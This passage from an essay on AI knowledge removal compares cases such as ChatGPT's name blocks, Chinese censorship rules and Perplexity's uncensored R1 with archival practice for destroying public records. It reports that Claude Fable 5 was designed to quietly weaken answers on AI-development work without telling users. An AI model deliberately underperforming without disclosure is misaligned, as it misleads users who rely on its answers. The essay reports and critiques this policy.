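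Requests for help with building advanced AI models got different treatment, which Anthropic described only in the 319-page system card. It has since revised that passage, but the programmer Simon Willison had copied it. According to the text that Willison (2026) quotes, the restriction covered work such as building pre-training systems or designing AI chips, and it would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, only less well. The card named three possible methods:

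- changing the user's prompt before the model processes it;
- adding "steering vectors", lists of numbers that shift the model's activations while it runs;
- fine-tuning a small number of weights.

The last two are forms of suppression. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. Its reason was that faster AI development elsewhere could produce equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models.

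AI researchers objected loudly. Fortune (2026) reported that critics felt a tool should either do what it was asked or tell the user it wouldn't. If a model deliberately weakens an answer without saying so, an engineer may build on that answer instead of going to another model, as they could after an open refusal.

Anthropic partly backed down the day after the release. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users...* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the company's apology for having "made the wrong tradeoff". Users would now see when a flagged request was sent to Opus 4.8, and developers using the programming interface would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic kept the restriction, arguing in part that foreign adversaries shouldn't be able to use Claude to improve their AI chips. Willison welcomed the notice but thought it would have been much better to drop this category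 of refusals entirely.

This is the best-documented case here. The system card now opens with a changelog, and its June 11 entry lists the sections that Anthropic changed when it replaced the hidden restriction. The entry doesn't include the old wording or the reasons for the change, but Willison's copy preserves the wording, and Anthropic gave its reasons in statements to journalists. The objections also depended on Anthropic having disclosed the restriction. It affected 0.03 percent of traffic, so outsiders might otherwise have taken a long time to notice it.

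Developers continue to give different users different access to the same model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) again uses two names for a single underlying model. Organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for the less restricted version. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse more kinds of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. A single list of missing knowledge wouldn't be enough for a model like this, because what it withholds depends on the user.

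Publicly disclosed restrictions can at least be revised. After consulting internal and external experts, Anthropic later rewrote the rules behind Fable 5's biology filter to allow a wider range of harmless uses, and retrained the filter to match.

### The names ChatGPT would not produce

In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It began an answer, stopped at the name and showed an error message. People soon found other names with the same effect, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain and Guido Scorza. Some users guessed that a powerful person had paid or sued to be erased from the model.

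OpenAI apparently blocked ChatGPT from producing several people's names after they objected to false claims it had made about them. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely described him as a convicted criminal in a bribery case in which he had been the whistleblower. Turley, an American law professor, had complained that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment allegation against him. The technology site Ars Technica reported in December 2024 that the block didn't affect people who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface. The models could therefore still produce the names, and a filter in the ChatGPT website and app was stopping them.

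OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it soon lifted that block. It didn't publish a list of blocked names or explain the others individually. The filter affected everyone who shared a blocked name, even if only one of them had complained. Without the API to compare against, users would have had little evidence of whether OpenAI had changed the model or only the software around it.

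### Censorship in Chinese models

China requires chatbots to withhold some political knowledge. The government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require public services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites subversion of the state. A technical standard issued in February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, requires developers to keep a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords. Developers should not use a source for training if a check finds that more than 5 percent of it is illegal or harmful. They also need at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them.

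The standard also caps refusals at 5 percent for a second set of questions, which covers subjects such as China's political system, history and culture. This gives developers a reason to train the model to give an acceptable answer instead of refusing, and such an answer is harder for users to recognize as censorship. The standard is more specific about its criteria than any Western system card discussed here, but the companies' keyword lists and test questions remain private.

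In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 political questions to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek's model refused 36 percent of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3 percent. When the Chinese models did answer, their answers tended to be shorter and less accurate. Censored Chinese websites in the training data could explain part of this. But the Chinese models also refused more often than the American ones when the questions were in English, which points to deliberate changes by the developers. The figures don't show which method a developer used, or whether the model still holds the missing facts.

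In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 model retrained to reverse its censorship. DeepSeek had published R1's weights the month before. According to Perplexity's announcement, *Open-sourcing R1 1776* (2025), human experts identified about 300 censored topics. The company used these to build a classifier, collected 40,000 prompts on the topics in several languages, and trained the model on factual answers to them. On a separate set of more than 1,000 questions, the retrained model rarely evaded them or repeated the Chinese government's position, and its mathematics and reasoning scores stayed about the same.

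R1 may well have contained the facts all along, with DeepSeek only suppressing them, but Perplexity supplied the answers during training, so R1 1776 could have learned some of them there. The retraining also wasn't entirely stable. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Rager and colleagues found that a smaller version of R1 1776 answered normally at full precision but went back to some of the old refusals after they compressed its weights.

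Perplexity chose the topics and decided what counted as a good answer, so its version reflects a company's judgment too. Anyone who distrusts that judgment can download both models and ask them the same questions.

### The cases compared

| Case | Knowledge affected | Method | Who made it public | Reason given | Ways to object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss, 2025 | Hazardous biology and other CBRN material; amount mostly unstated | Filtering and thinning out training data | OpenAI | Safety | No specific route announced, but anyone can retrain the open weights |
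| Claude Opus 4.7, 2026 | Some hacking skills; amount unstated | Unnamed change during training, plus filters | Anthropic | Risk of misuse | Professionals can apply for access, which may not restore weakened skills |
| Claude Fable 5, AI development, 2026 | Full-strength help with building advanced AI | Hidden weakening of answers, then a visible switch to a weaker model | Anthropic, in its system card | Risks of faster AI development; later also national security | Public protest ended the secrecy but not the restriction |
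| Claude Fable 5, biology and cybersecurity, 2026 | The strongest model's answers on risky subjects | Filters and a visible switch to a weaker model | Anthropic | Risk of misuse | Vetted organizations can apply for access |
| Names in ChatGPT, 2024 | Any answer containing certain names | Filter outside the model | Users | A mistake, for "David Mayer"; none for the others | Public complaints; OpenAI lifted one block quickly |
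| Chinese chatbots, since 2023 | Politically sensitive facts and opinions | Data filtering, training and keyword blocking, in unknown proportions | The state published the rules; outside researchers measured the effects | Law and "core socialist values" | Users can complain to the company, but it must still follow the state's rules |
| R1 1776, 2025 | DeepSeek R1's refusals and official answers on about 300 topics | Further training | Perplexity | Factual, uncensored answers | Anyone can compare the two sets of weights or retrain either |

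## The view that removals should be recorded like the destruction of public records

The first of the four views is that AI companies should remove knowledge from a model much as US federal agencies destroy files. They would need outside permission and an approved rule that anyone could read afterwards, and the public would have a chance to object before the removal.

This view allows removal. Federal agencies create billions of records a year, and the National Archives' *Guide to Inventorying, Scheduling, and Disposition of Federal Records* (2025) explains that the Archives preserves only the few with archival value. Proponents worry about who judges that value. People who destroy something tend to think of their own needs, but often other people miss it years later. If the people destroying it must publish a reason in advance, others can point out what they overlooked. Requiring them to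 leave a lasting entry as well lets later readers at least find out that something is missing.

### Who should choose what to destroy

Archivists have disagreed for a century about who should choose which records to destroy. Hilary Jenkinson, a British archivist, argued in *Manual of Archive Administration* (1922) that the office that created the records should choose. He saw records as impartial by-products of official business and thought neither archivists nor historians were competent to select among them. In his view, an office could destroy what it no longer needed, provided it based the decision on its practical business and didn't think of itself as producing evidence for history.

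Applying that to AI would leave every removal to the developer, which is roughly how things stand. But Jenkinson's proviso would exclude some removals. A company that drops an old product manual from its training data is following its practical needs. If it removes a chatbot's knowledge of a massacre to please a government, it is deciding what people will later know about the past, and Jenkinson's defence does not cover that.

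When the American archivist T. R. Schellenberg published *Modern Archives* in 1956, offices were producing far more paper than any archive could hold, and Schellenberg wanted archivists to choose what to keep. Records that are no longer useful to the office that made them can still have two kinds of value for outsiders. They have evidential value if they show how the office was organized and what it did, and informational value if they tell readers about the people, places and problems it dealt with. To have much informational value, a record should contain information that readers can't find elsewhere, in a form they can use, on a matter of some importance.

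Most of the knowledge in a language model scores poorly on that test because it came from books and websites that still exist. An old model may have more evidential value, since its checkpoint shows what answers a company's chatbot would have given people in a particular month.

Schellenberg's approach depends on archivists who know the records, but when the US archives approved FBI requests to destroy files in 1945 and 1946, its archivists relied on the FBI's own descriptions of the files. The archives didn't review those decisions until 1978, under public pressure. Historians, journalists and campaign groups sued in 1979, and in 1983 a federal appeals court required the archives to explain which factors it had weighed. An outside reviewer of AI removals would begin in much the same position as those archivists, knowing the model mainly through the company's account of it.

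The Canadian archivist Terry Cook thought archivists should study what an institution does, how it makes decisions and how citizens deal with it before appraising its documents, an approach Cook called macroappraisal. Cook also warned that marginalized people often appear in archives only through their contact with institutions, so archivists have to pay deliberate attention to them. Applying macroappraisal to an AI model would mean asking what people use it for before asking which facts to remove. The same fact about a drug might matter a great deal in a model that answers patients' questions but hardly at all in one that writes advertising slogans.

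### How a US agency gets permission

The agency first drafts a schedule that describes a group of records and proposes how long to keep them, and one of its officials certifies that the agency won't need them after that. An appraiser at the National Archives then judges whether they have enough "administrative, legal, research, or other value" to keep, which is the test in the U.S. Code's *Examination by Archivist of lists and schedules of records lacking preservation value* (2020).

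Next, the National Archives invites public comments. Its April notice, *Records Schedules; Availability and Request for Comments* (2026), gave the public 45 days to respond to seven schedules, including those for the federal prison system's records of dispensing medication and the Archives' own files of disposal requests. The Archives posts each schedule online with the appraiser's memo and publishes the comments. It may revise the schedule before sending it to the Archivist, who heads the institution, for approval. Commenters get a written reply only after the schedule is approved. The approved schedule then joins a public collection that goes back to 1973.

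According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *How do agencies schedule temporary records?*, an approved schedule for records that keep accumulating gives the agency continuing authority to destroy them. The agency must keep the records until the scheduled period ends and then destroy them. The Archives treats records as permanent until they have a schedule.

Even when a schedule allows an agency to destroy records, the Archives can withdraw its permission, and a court can order the agency to keep them longer. Agencies must also respect legal holds, which are instructions to preserve anything relevant to a lawsuit or investigation. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Unlawful or Accidental Removal, Defacing, Alteration, or Destruction of Records* (2009) classes the destruction of records as unlawful if they are under such a hold or have been requested under the Freedom of Information Act.

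US federal rules are loose about documenting each act of destruction. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Implementing Disposition* (2009) requires a witness when an agency or its contractor destroys restricted paper records, but it contains no general duty to log every disposal. For guidance, it cites ISO 15489, an international standard for records management, including its sections on deciding how long to keep records and on disposing of them. According to the National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 4.1, Records Management Records*, agencies must keep their information about destruction for at least six years and may then discard it. A historian fifty years later can therefore look up the rule that allowed the destruction but may find no record that it took place. The lasting logs of New South Wales are better in this respect. The British duty on public authorities to be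 able to explain why they no longer hold something is also better in principle, because they would hardly be able to explain it without some record of the reason.

When an agency destroys records without permission, deliberately or accidentally, it must promptly report this to the National Archives. The report must describe the records, the exact circumstances, the safeguards against further losses and any attempts to recover what was lost. Offenders can face a fine or prison. According to the National Archives' *Unauthorized Dispositions*, the Archives also takes tips from journalists and private citizens, and it publishes open and closed cases online.

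These rules do not guarantee obedience. In August 2026 American Oversight (2026), a watchdog group, demanded that the Interior Department stop its alleged shredding of records and use of disappearing messages. On November 4 Democrats on the House Committee on Education and Workforce asked AmeriCorps, the federal volunteering agency, for a written assurance that nobody there had destroyed or would destroy records. The rules gave both groups something definite to demand, which chatbot users mostly lack.

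### The immigration detention files

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which oversees immigrant detention in the United States, tried to schedule its detainee records for destruction. The attempt was a hard test of the procedure for destroying public records. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2021) sets out the history.

In October 2015, ICE submitted a schedule for eleven kinds of records. It proposed to keep files on alleged sexual abuse and assault for 20 years, records of calls to a detention hotline for five, and weekly monitoring reports from detention centres and files on detainees placed in segregation for three. ICE initially valued its reviews of detainee deaths more highly than the Archives' appraiser did. It proposed to keep them permanently, but the appraiser suggested about 50 years because the reviews didn't document significant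 actions by federal officials, the rights of US citizens or the national experience. ICE then cut the period to 20 years.

In a four-page memo dated June 2017, the appraiser found "little or no research value" in the death reviews and four other categories but gave no reasons, and did not discuss the research value of the sexual abuse files.

The Archives received about 25,000 comments after it published the proposal that July, most of them supporting a petition from the American Civil Liberties Union. According to the National Archives' *ICE Detainee Records Schedule Nears Completion* (2019), this was a record number of comments. Twenty-eight members of Congress wrote that scholars and legislators would one day want to know how the country had treated immigrants in this period.

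The Archives raised the retention period for the sexual abuse files to 25 years and for the hotline and segregation records to seven. It also found that two ICE offices held overlapping files on deaths, and made one set permanent. (The subject line of the National Archives' *Consolidated Reply* (2019) to the comments names the wrong immigration agency.) In a second round of comments in June 2019, two professors at Durham University in England submitted their paper based on documents from ICE detention centres, as evidence that researchers were already using such records. The Archives replied that it expected research use to be "more contemporary rather than many years into the future", and that it considered records of high-level decisions more significant than the perspectives of everyone involved. David Ferriero, then the Archivist, approved the schedule on December 11, 2019.

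Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, challenged the approval in court with other plaintiffs. Judge Amit Mehta based his decision on two of their seven arguments. He found that the Archives had not meaningfully considered research value, as the law and its own policy required. He also found that it had failed to answer significant comments on the point, because its line about "contemporary" use gave a conclusion without any reasoning. Mehta's *Order* (2021), issued on March 12, cancelled the approval for the sexual abuse files, the temporary set of death files, and the segregation, monitoring and hotline records. It sent all five back to the Archives to reconsider their research value, without deciding that they were worth keeping.

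The approval stood for one category, ICE's reports on escaped detainees, because no commenter had argued that researchers needed them. The memo had dismissed their research value just as curtly as that of the other categories. Mehta wrote that the court might have accepted the Archives' silence on those other categories if so many people hadn't objected. The protection therefore works only for removals that somebody knows about and cares enough to dispute.

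Mehta also pointed to an older mistake, the immigration service's destruction of many records of how it enforced the Chinese Exclusion Act, which barred most Chinese immigration from 1882. Some officials had seen little or no future value in such records, which historians now regard as priceless. The service had also wrongly believed that other files summarized or duplicated many of the destroyed records.

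The schedule itself is a good example of a paper trail. The National Archives' *Request for Records Disposition Authority* for these records lists thirteen dated actions, from ICE's first certification in 2015 to Ferriero's approval, each with a name and a job title. By March 15, 2021, three days after the ruling, it also listed the five items as inactive, with a citation to the court case and a note that nobody could use them to dispose of records.

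The case supports the first view mainly because the plaintiffs could read the appraiser's memo. They could not have criticized a secret memo that gave no reasons. But publication alone achieved only longer retention periods and one permanent set of death files, and a court had to insist on proper reasons. An AI company could publish every removal and still ignore thousands of objections, which would limit the register's usefulness.

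### The Windrush landing cards

The Windrush generation are people who moved from the Caribbean to Britain between 1948 and the early 1970s. Many had the right to stay but no papers to prove it, and some faced deportation as the government tightened immigration checks. Their landing cards had recorded when they arrived. In October 2010 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, threw thousands of these cards away, as The Independent and other outlets reported in 2018. A former employee quoted by Civil Service World said staff had warned managers that this would make life harder for older Caribbean-born residents.

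The Home Office said it was misleading to suggest that officials would have used the landing cards in immigration cases. According to STV News' *Windrush landing cards were destroyed by Home Office*, it also argued that the information was of limited use and that keeping the cards might have broken data protection law. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, however, argued in *Windrush landing cards destruction* (2020) that the destruction left many people without crucial evidence of their right to live in Britain.

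It is hard to establish how many people a landing card would have saved, and the demand for documents caused much of the harm. Still, the case shows why a log alone isn't enough. From an entry reading "landing cards, destroyed October 2010", a pensioner facing deportation would have learned only that the evidence was gone. Public notice beforehand might have brought the staff's warning to people who could act on it. The official inquiry's report, *Windrush Lessons Learned Review* (Williams, 2020), concluded more generally that the Home Office needed greater external scrutiny.

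The Home Office's appeal to data protection may also be relevant to AI companies. Privacy is a good reason to delete many things, but the people whose data was deleted in this case may have been the ones who most needed it kept.

### The same practices applied to models

*Lessons from Archives* (Jo and Gebru, 2019) is the best-known attempt to bring archival practice into machine learning. It contrasts how computer scientists and archives collect material. Computer scientists often took whatever training data the web offered, while archives started with a mission statement and then narrowed it down. At the Hoover Archives in California, committees set the mission and collecting policy, and professional curators judge whether a collection is worth having. Staff then go through the collection by folder or document and may still discard material for privacy or irrelevance.

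Archivists also record their decisions, and Jo and Gebru recommend that dataset makers do the same for everything they add or exclude. They considered such layers of review unheard of in machine learning. Their example was GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, whose developers gathered 8 million documents by following links from Reddit posts with at least three net upvotes, in effect leaving the appraisal to Reddit's users.

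That recommendation directly covers the filtering of training data, since filtering means selecting which documents to leave out. However, Jo and Gebru were writing about datasets, so extending their idea to unlearning or editing a finished model is an inference, as are the counterparts in this table.

| Practice in records offices | Counterpart for a model | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|
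| Retention schedule | A published removal policy, listing the classes of knowledge the company removes and why | Schedules mostly set a time limit, while removals tend to answer a complaint or a new risk |
| Disposal authority | Sign-off by a named person or committee | The Archivist is outside the agency; the company's approver probably works for the company |
| Disposal log | Removal record | An office can count the boxes it destroyed, but a company can't list everything a model lost |
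| Provenance record | Version history, tracing each release to its training data, earlier checkpoint and later changes | Software around the model can also withhold answers |
| Notice and comment | Advance notice of broad removals, with replies to objections | Notice may draw attention to dangerous material |
| Legal hold | Keeping the old checkpoint while a dispute lasts | The checkpoint contains what somebody wants deleted |
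| Report of unauthorized destruction | Report of knowledge lost by accident in an update | The company may not notice the loss |

Suppose a company wants its public chatbot to stop explaining how to make viruses more infectious. Under its removal policy, a named safety officer approves the change. The company announces it in general terms some weeks ahead, and virologists write in to explain which related subjects they need for vaccine work. The company replies, adjusts the retain set, runs the unlearning and files a removal record. If a hospital disputes the result, the company keeps the earlier checkpoint until they settle the dispute. None of these steps is technically difficult, but the wait may be unacceptable if the danger is serious.

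Speed is a problem for the analogy. The ICE schedule took more than four years to approve, while Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within six months in 2026. Records offices handle volume through continuing authority, and AI companies could do the same. A company might process thousands of requests to remove home addresses under a single standing rule, without a public notice for each. It would need separate approval for anything the rule didn't cover, just as federal agencies must keep records that have no schedule. That would reserve the slow procedure for rarer and more contestable removals, such as removing knowledge of a historical event or a whole branch of biology.

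If Anthropic had kept a version history in the archival sense, its changelog for Fable 5 would have preserved both the old and new wording of the hidden restriction, side by side, with the name of whoever approved each.

### What the National Archives counts as an AI record

The National Archives has started to apply its rules to AI, though to address problems other than unlearning. Its August 2026 memo, *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, explains when AI materials become federal records. Algorithms, models and code that an agency writes, or pays someone to write, probably qualify, as do copies of agency records used to train AI. Commercial products such as ChatGPT and Gemini don't qualify unless an agency modifies them significantly.

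An agency that unlearned something from its own model could therefore be altering or replacing a federal record. The consequences might not be very strict, because existing general schedules already cover software that agencies develop themselves, as well as records of testing and auditing AI systems. They also let agencies destroy an "intermediary" record, meaning one used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. The memo doesn't discuss checkpoints, but an agency could argue that an old checkpoint is intermediary and delete it as soon as the new model is ready. If that argument succeeded, the rules would let the agency destroy the best evidence of what the removal did. Training data has more protection for now. No general schedule covers data that agencies keep only for training AI, so an agency needs separate permission before destroying it.

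Most of the models that officials use fall outside these rules. Will (2026), in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, reports that AI tools had more than 3.4 million users across the US government in May. If an official relies on a chatbot's answer for a decision and saves the exchange in an agency system, the exchange probably becomes a record, but the commercial model that produced the answer does not. If the company then changed the model, a reviewer could read the answer but couldn't put the question to the same model again. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies which fail to record their AI interactions shield their decisions from oversight. If changes to the models also went unrecorded, that oversight would be even harder to restore.

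### Is a model enough like an archive?

Archivists keep a record because it is evidence of something that happened. When an official fills in a landing card, for example, the card becomes part of the event it documents. Nobody trains a language model to document anything, and removing the plot of a novel from a chatbot destroys no evidence of a past transaction. The National Archives treats some models as records, but it does so because agencies made them for their own work, regardless of the facts the models contain. The critics are right on this point, so the analogy has to rest on a company's decision to remove a subject, not on the model. That decision is an event, and the company can record it whether or not the model is an archive.

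A more serious problem with the comparison is that knowledge in a model isn't stored in separable units. An office that burns forty boxes of records can log exactly those forty boxes. A company may write "virology" in its removal record when some virology remains in the model and some harmless immunology has been lost. Archivists can schedule a whole series for destruction without listing every page, but they know that its contents are in the boxes. A removal record can reliably describe what the company intended and did, but it needs test results to show which knowledge was removed and which remains.

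A stronger objection is that the sources usually survive. A landing card may have been the only proof of when somebody arrived, whereas a novel removed from a chatbot is still in the library. By Schellenberg's standard of uniqueness, most removals would need no appraisal. But the Chinese Exclusion files show why claims that other copies exist need checking, since officials believed in duplicates that didn't exist. A company that justifies a removal by pointing to other sources could reasonably be required to name a few. This would be quick for a published book but might be impossible for a web page that has since vanished.

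Another objection is that a private company may not owe the public any explanation. Federal records carry legal duties because they belong to the government. A publisher can let a book go out of print, and an encyclopedia's editors can cut an article, without asking anyone.

Defenders of the first view can reply that people increasingly learn through AI models. Someone who asks a chatbot about a massacre and gets a bland answer may never look for books about it, because nothing in the answer suggests that there is more to find. On this argument, removing knowledge from a widely used model is like removing every card on a subject from a library's catalogue. The books would still be there, but far fewer readers would reach them.

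The reply is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The figure of 3.4 million government users shows that many officials use these tools, but not how often they use them to look up facts or check the answers they get. Many chatbots can also search the web, so they may still find a page about something removed from the model, and users can ask a competitor's model the same question. The argument is strongest for a broad subject that several popular models lose at about the same time, especially if they still answer fluently as though nothing were missing. It hardly applies to a private person's address. Even in the strongest case, it supports telling users what a company has removed and letting them object, but not requiring the company to preserve the old model.

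## The view that removals should stay confidential

People who want removals to stay confidential think that a public entry can cause some of the harm the removal was meant to prevent. A log of erased personal data can again expose the person who asked for the removal. A list of dangerous subjects can show people who want to misuse them where to look. Detailed criteria can reveal trade secrets and help people get around the rules. Privacy protects the person who asked for the removal and secrecy about hazards protects the public, but secrecy about criteria mostly protects the company, which others could use a public record to hold to account. Most of the evidence comes from search engines and computer security, so applying it to AI models is largely an inference.

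### Writing down what somebody wanted forgotten

Suppose a man asks a company to remove his twenty-year-old fraud conviction from its chatbot, and the company agrees. A full entry in a public log would give his name, the conviction and the date of his request. Someone who had never heard of the conviction could find it there, and would also learn that he wanted to hide it.

Search engines have faced this problem since May 2014, when the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against Google in the Google Spain case. The ruling, quoted in the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 5/2019 on the criteria of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020), requires a search engine, on request and under certain conditions, to remove links to pages about a person from the results for that person's name, even if the pages themselves are lawful. Google's *European privacy requests Search removals FAQs*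 gives the example of an article about John Smith's trip to Paris. After a successful request, the article no longer appears in a search for "john smith", but it still appears in a search for "trip to paris". Delisting therefore resembles suppression more than erasure, because the page stays online and people can still find it through other searches.

Google publishes totals for delisting requests and describes some of its decisions without naming the people involved. According to its *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*, people had made 1,728,375 requests by February 2025, covering about 6.8 million web addresses. Google had delisted 51.3 percent of the addresses it had reached a decision on. Private individuals made about 91 percent of the requests that Google has sorted by type of requester since 2016.

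For years Google also notified the owners of the affected websites. Search Engine Land's *Media Companies Republishing Google Right-To-Be-Forgotten Links* reports that news organizations, including the BBC, often responded by publishing the story again or listing the delisted links. The New York Times was more careful with notices about five of its articles. According to Fortune (2014), it identified two of them but mentioned the other three, two wedding announcements and a paid death notice, only in general terms. Fortune defended naming the two because they gave "some of the only concrete clues" to how Google was applying the ruling. The notices informed the public, but the requesters' privacy then depended on each editor's restraint.

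### The Swedish case and the Lumen database

In March 2020 Sweden's data protection authority, then called Datainspektionen, fined Google 75 million kronor, about €7 million. Of this, 50 million was for the notices Google sent to website owners and for misleading people about them in the request form. The notices gave a web address and said that Google had delisted it after a request, but didn't name the requester. The authority said this was still enough to identify the person. If the page contains several names, its owner can search Google for each one, and the page will be missing from the results for whoever made the request. The authority also considered it sensitive in itself that someone had made a successful request, partly because such pages often concern crime or other especially private matters.

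The same trick could work on a chatbot. If a log named a newspaper article but not the person whose information was removed, a reader could ask the chatbot about everyone in the article. A blank answer would be weaker evidence of removal than a missing search result, because models often fail to recall facts that nobody has removed. Keeping the log secret wouldn't protect the person completely, since researchers can sometimes identify deleted data by comparing a model before and after unlearning.

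Google argued that website owners had a legitimate interest in these decisions and that the public had an interest in avoiding wrong ones. Datainspektionen replied that an owner couldn't tell whether a decision was wrong without knowing what the requester had argued. It ordered Google to stop notifying owners unless the requester wanted it to. The case counts against a minimal public log as a compromise, because the bare notice exposed the requester and still didn't give the owner enough information to contest the decision.

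The courts largely agreed. Edvardsen's *Swedish court rejects Google's appeal in RTBF case* explains that the Stockholm Administrative Court upheld the 50 million kronor but cut the rest of the fine from 25 million to 2 million. Lexology reports that an appeal court also found the notices illegal. The Supreme Administrative Court then refused to hear the case. Digital Policy Alert's *Rejected Supreme Administrative Court appeal in IMY case against Google* dates the refusal to December 2022, though Google has said that the decision took effect in December 2023.

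Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Removed Details From Right To Be Forgotten EU Takedown Notices* reports that Google's notices no longer list the affected pages anywhere in the world. Website owners can still ask Google to reconsider, but a newspaper can hardly argue for relisting an article if it doesn't know which ones Google has delisted.

European regulators have not completely ruled out notifying website owners. In its 2020 guidelines, the EDPB repeated earlier advice that search engines should not routinely notify them, because the law gave search engines no basis for doing so. The EDPB's *Search engine delisting* (2026), a checklist from June, says only that search engines generally don't need to. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2020) had objected that a separate EU law on online platforms seemed to require notice. Datainspektionen rejected that argument in Google's case,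 partly because the law had not yet taken effect and was not meant to override data protection.

The Lumen database, an independent research project that collects and publishes requests to take down online content, is closer to a public removal register. The law firm Linklaters explains that Google sent Lumen removal requests to make its own removals more transparent. In May 2022 Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) fined Google €10 million, half of it for these transfers, according to another law firm, CMS. The AEPD (2022) found that Google had passed on people's identities, email addresses, reasons and the web addresses they complained about, without letting them object. It concluded that sending this information to another public database in practice defeated the purpose of asking for erasure. The agency ordered Google to delete the data and to urge Lumen to do the same, and CPO Magazine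 reports that Lumen said it had complied.

Neither regulator ordered Google to stop publishing its totals, and their objections depended on the rights of the individuals who had made the requests. The privacy argument is strong for removals of home addresses and old convictions. It doesn't cover removals requested by governments and businesses, which have no comparable right to privacy and whose requests the public would have most reason to contest.

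### Totals and closed files

Publishing totals by category is the simplest reply to the privacy argument, because readers can learn something about how the system works without learning anyone's name. *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten*, a 2019 Google study, analysed 3.2 million web addresses that people had asked the company to delist. It found that 17 percent of removals concerned a requester's legal history, and that just 1,000 requesters had made 16 percent of the requests.

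An AI company could publish similar figures, reporting for example that in three months it removed 40,000 home addresses, twelve books and, at the request of governments, two historical subjects. A total is probably all that most readers need for the addresses, because those removals are numerous and similar. Totals work badly for rare removals that differ from each other, such as the historical subjects, because they leave out the most important information, which is what was removed.

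Readers also have to trust whoever counts the removals. Google's *Search removals under European privacy law visible changes* records that the company found an error and lowered its total by 65,063 web addresses in December 2019. Outsiders would have struggled to find that error because Google held the requests. Anonymous examples give more detail than totals, but leaving out a name may not conceal the person's identity. One of Google's examples concerns an Austrian student, banned nationalist lyrics and the invitation to a fraternity event, and anyone who followed the affair might recognize it.

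Archivists can also keep a record but close it for a set period. *Archival Ethics and Respecting the Right to Be Forgotten*, by the archivist Note (2026), lists this alongside redaction and anonymization as an alternative to deletion. It also recommends that archives log why they granted or refused each erasure request. A company could follow both practices by publishing its totals now and keeping the full entries closed until, say, the people in them had died. Historians could then learn whether it had removed embarrassing facts about politicians on privacy grounds.

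A closed file doesn't help anyone who needs to object now. If a log of the destroyed Windrush landing cards had been closed for fifty years, it would have been useless to the people facing deportation. Keeping a closed log would also require the company to retain personal data that somebody had asked it to erase. As Note explains, European law lets archives refuse some erasure requests to protect archiving in the public interest, but a company that logs its own removals may not qualify for that exception.

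### Showing people where the danger is

The more precisely an entry describes dangerous knowledge, the more useful it is to people who want to misuse that knowledge. OpenAI's statement that it filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the training data for gpt-oss doesn't help anyone make a weapon. But suppose a company logged the removal of a specific method for making a certain toxin last longer in the air. Readers would learn that the method exists, that experts took it seriously and that an earlier version of the model could explain it. If the company had published that version's weights, readers would also know which version to download.

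In December 2026, two AI companies had to decide how much to disclose about a hazard, though it involved encryption rather than the removal of knowledge from a model. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, posed no immediate threat to the public, and did not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers.

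The companies restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact timelines of the discoveries. They also tightened security around their most capable models. The closest they came to a removal was promising more safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They did not describe these safeguards or mention unlearning, so the safeguards could be only filters or refusals.

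The companies could not keep the whole matter secret, because anyone using the weak encryption needed a reason to replace it. They supported the US government's call to speed up the move to the new standards and brought their own move forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

Outsiders soon began to guess what the companies had held back. On December 2 the National Security Agency, the US government's codebreaking agency, had published guidance telling operators of classified and military networks to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use, as *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes what Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely respected cryptography library, inferred from the methods the guidance flagged. He thought the secret might be a way to attack 256-bit elliptic curves, a common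 basis for web encryption, without a quantum computer. The security expert Bruce Schneier separately reported hearing from a reliable source that one such curve was "broken", a word that cryptographers use more loosely than most people. The companies named no algorithms in their statement, so it confirmed neither account.

Valsorda's inference points to a general problem with limited disclosure. The NSA had to tell operators which methods to stop using, and that advice gave clues about where the weakness was. A removal record could do the same. If a company tells vaccine researchers exactly which questions its model no longer answers properly, it also tells anyone who wants to misuse the answers. Vagueness can also do harm. Soghoian describes people panicking for lack of solid information and warns that a rushed upgrade could take important systems offline.

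### Showing the record only to an inspector

A company could publish a general statement and show the full entry only to an inspector, who would check what the company had removed and why. In the cryptography case, the two companies reported their findings to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

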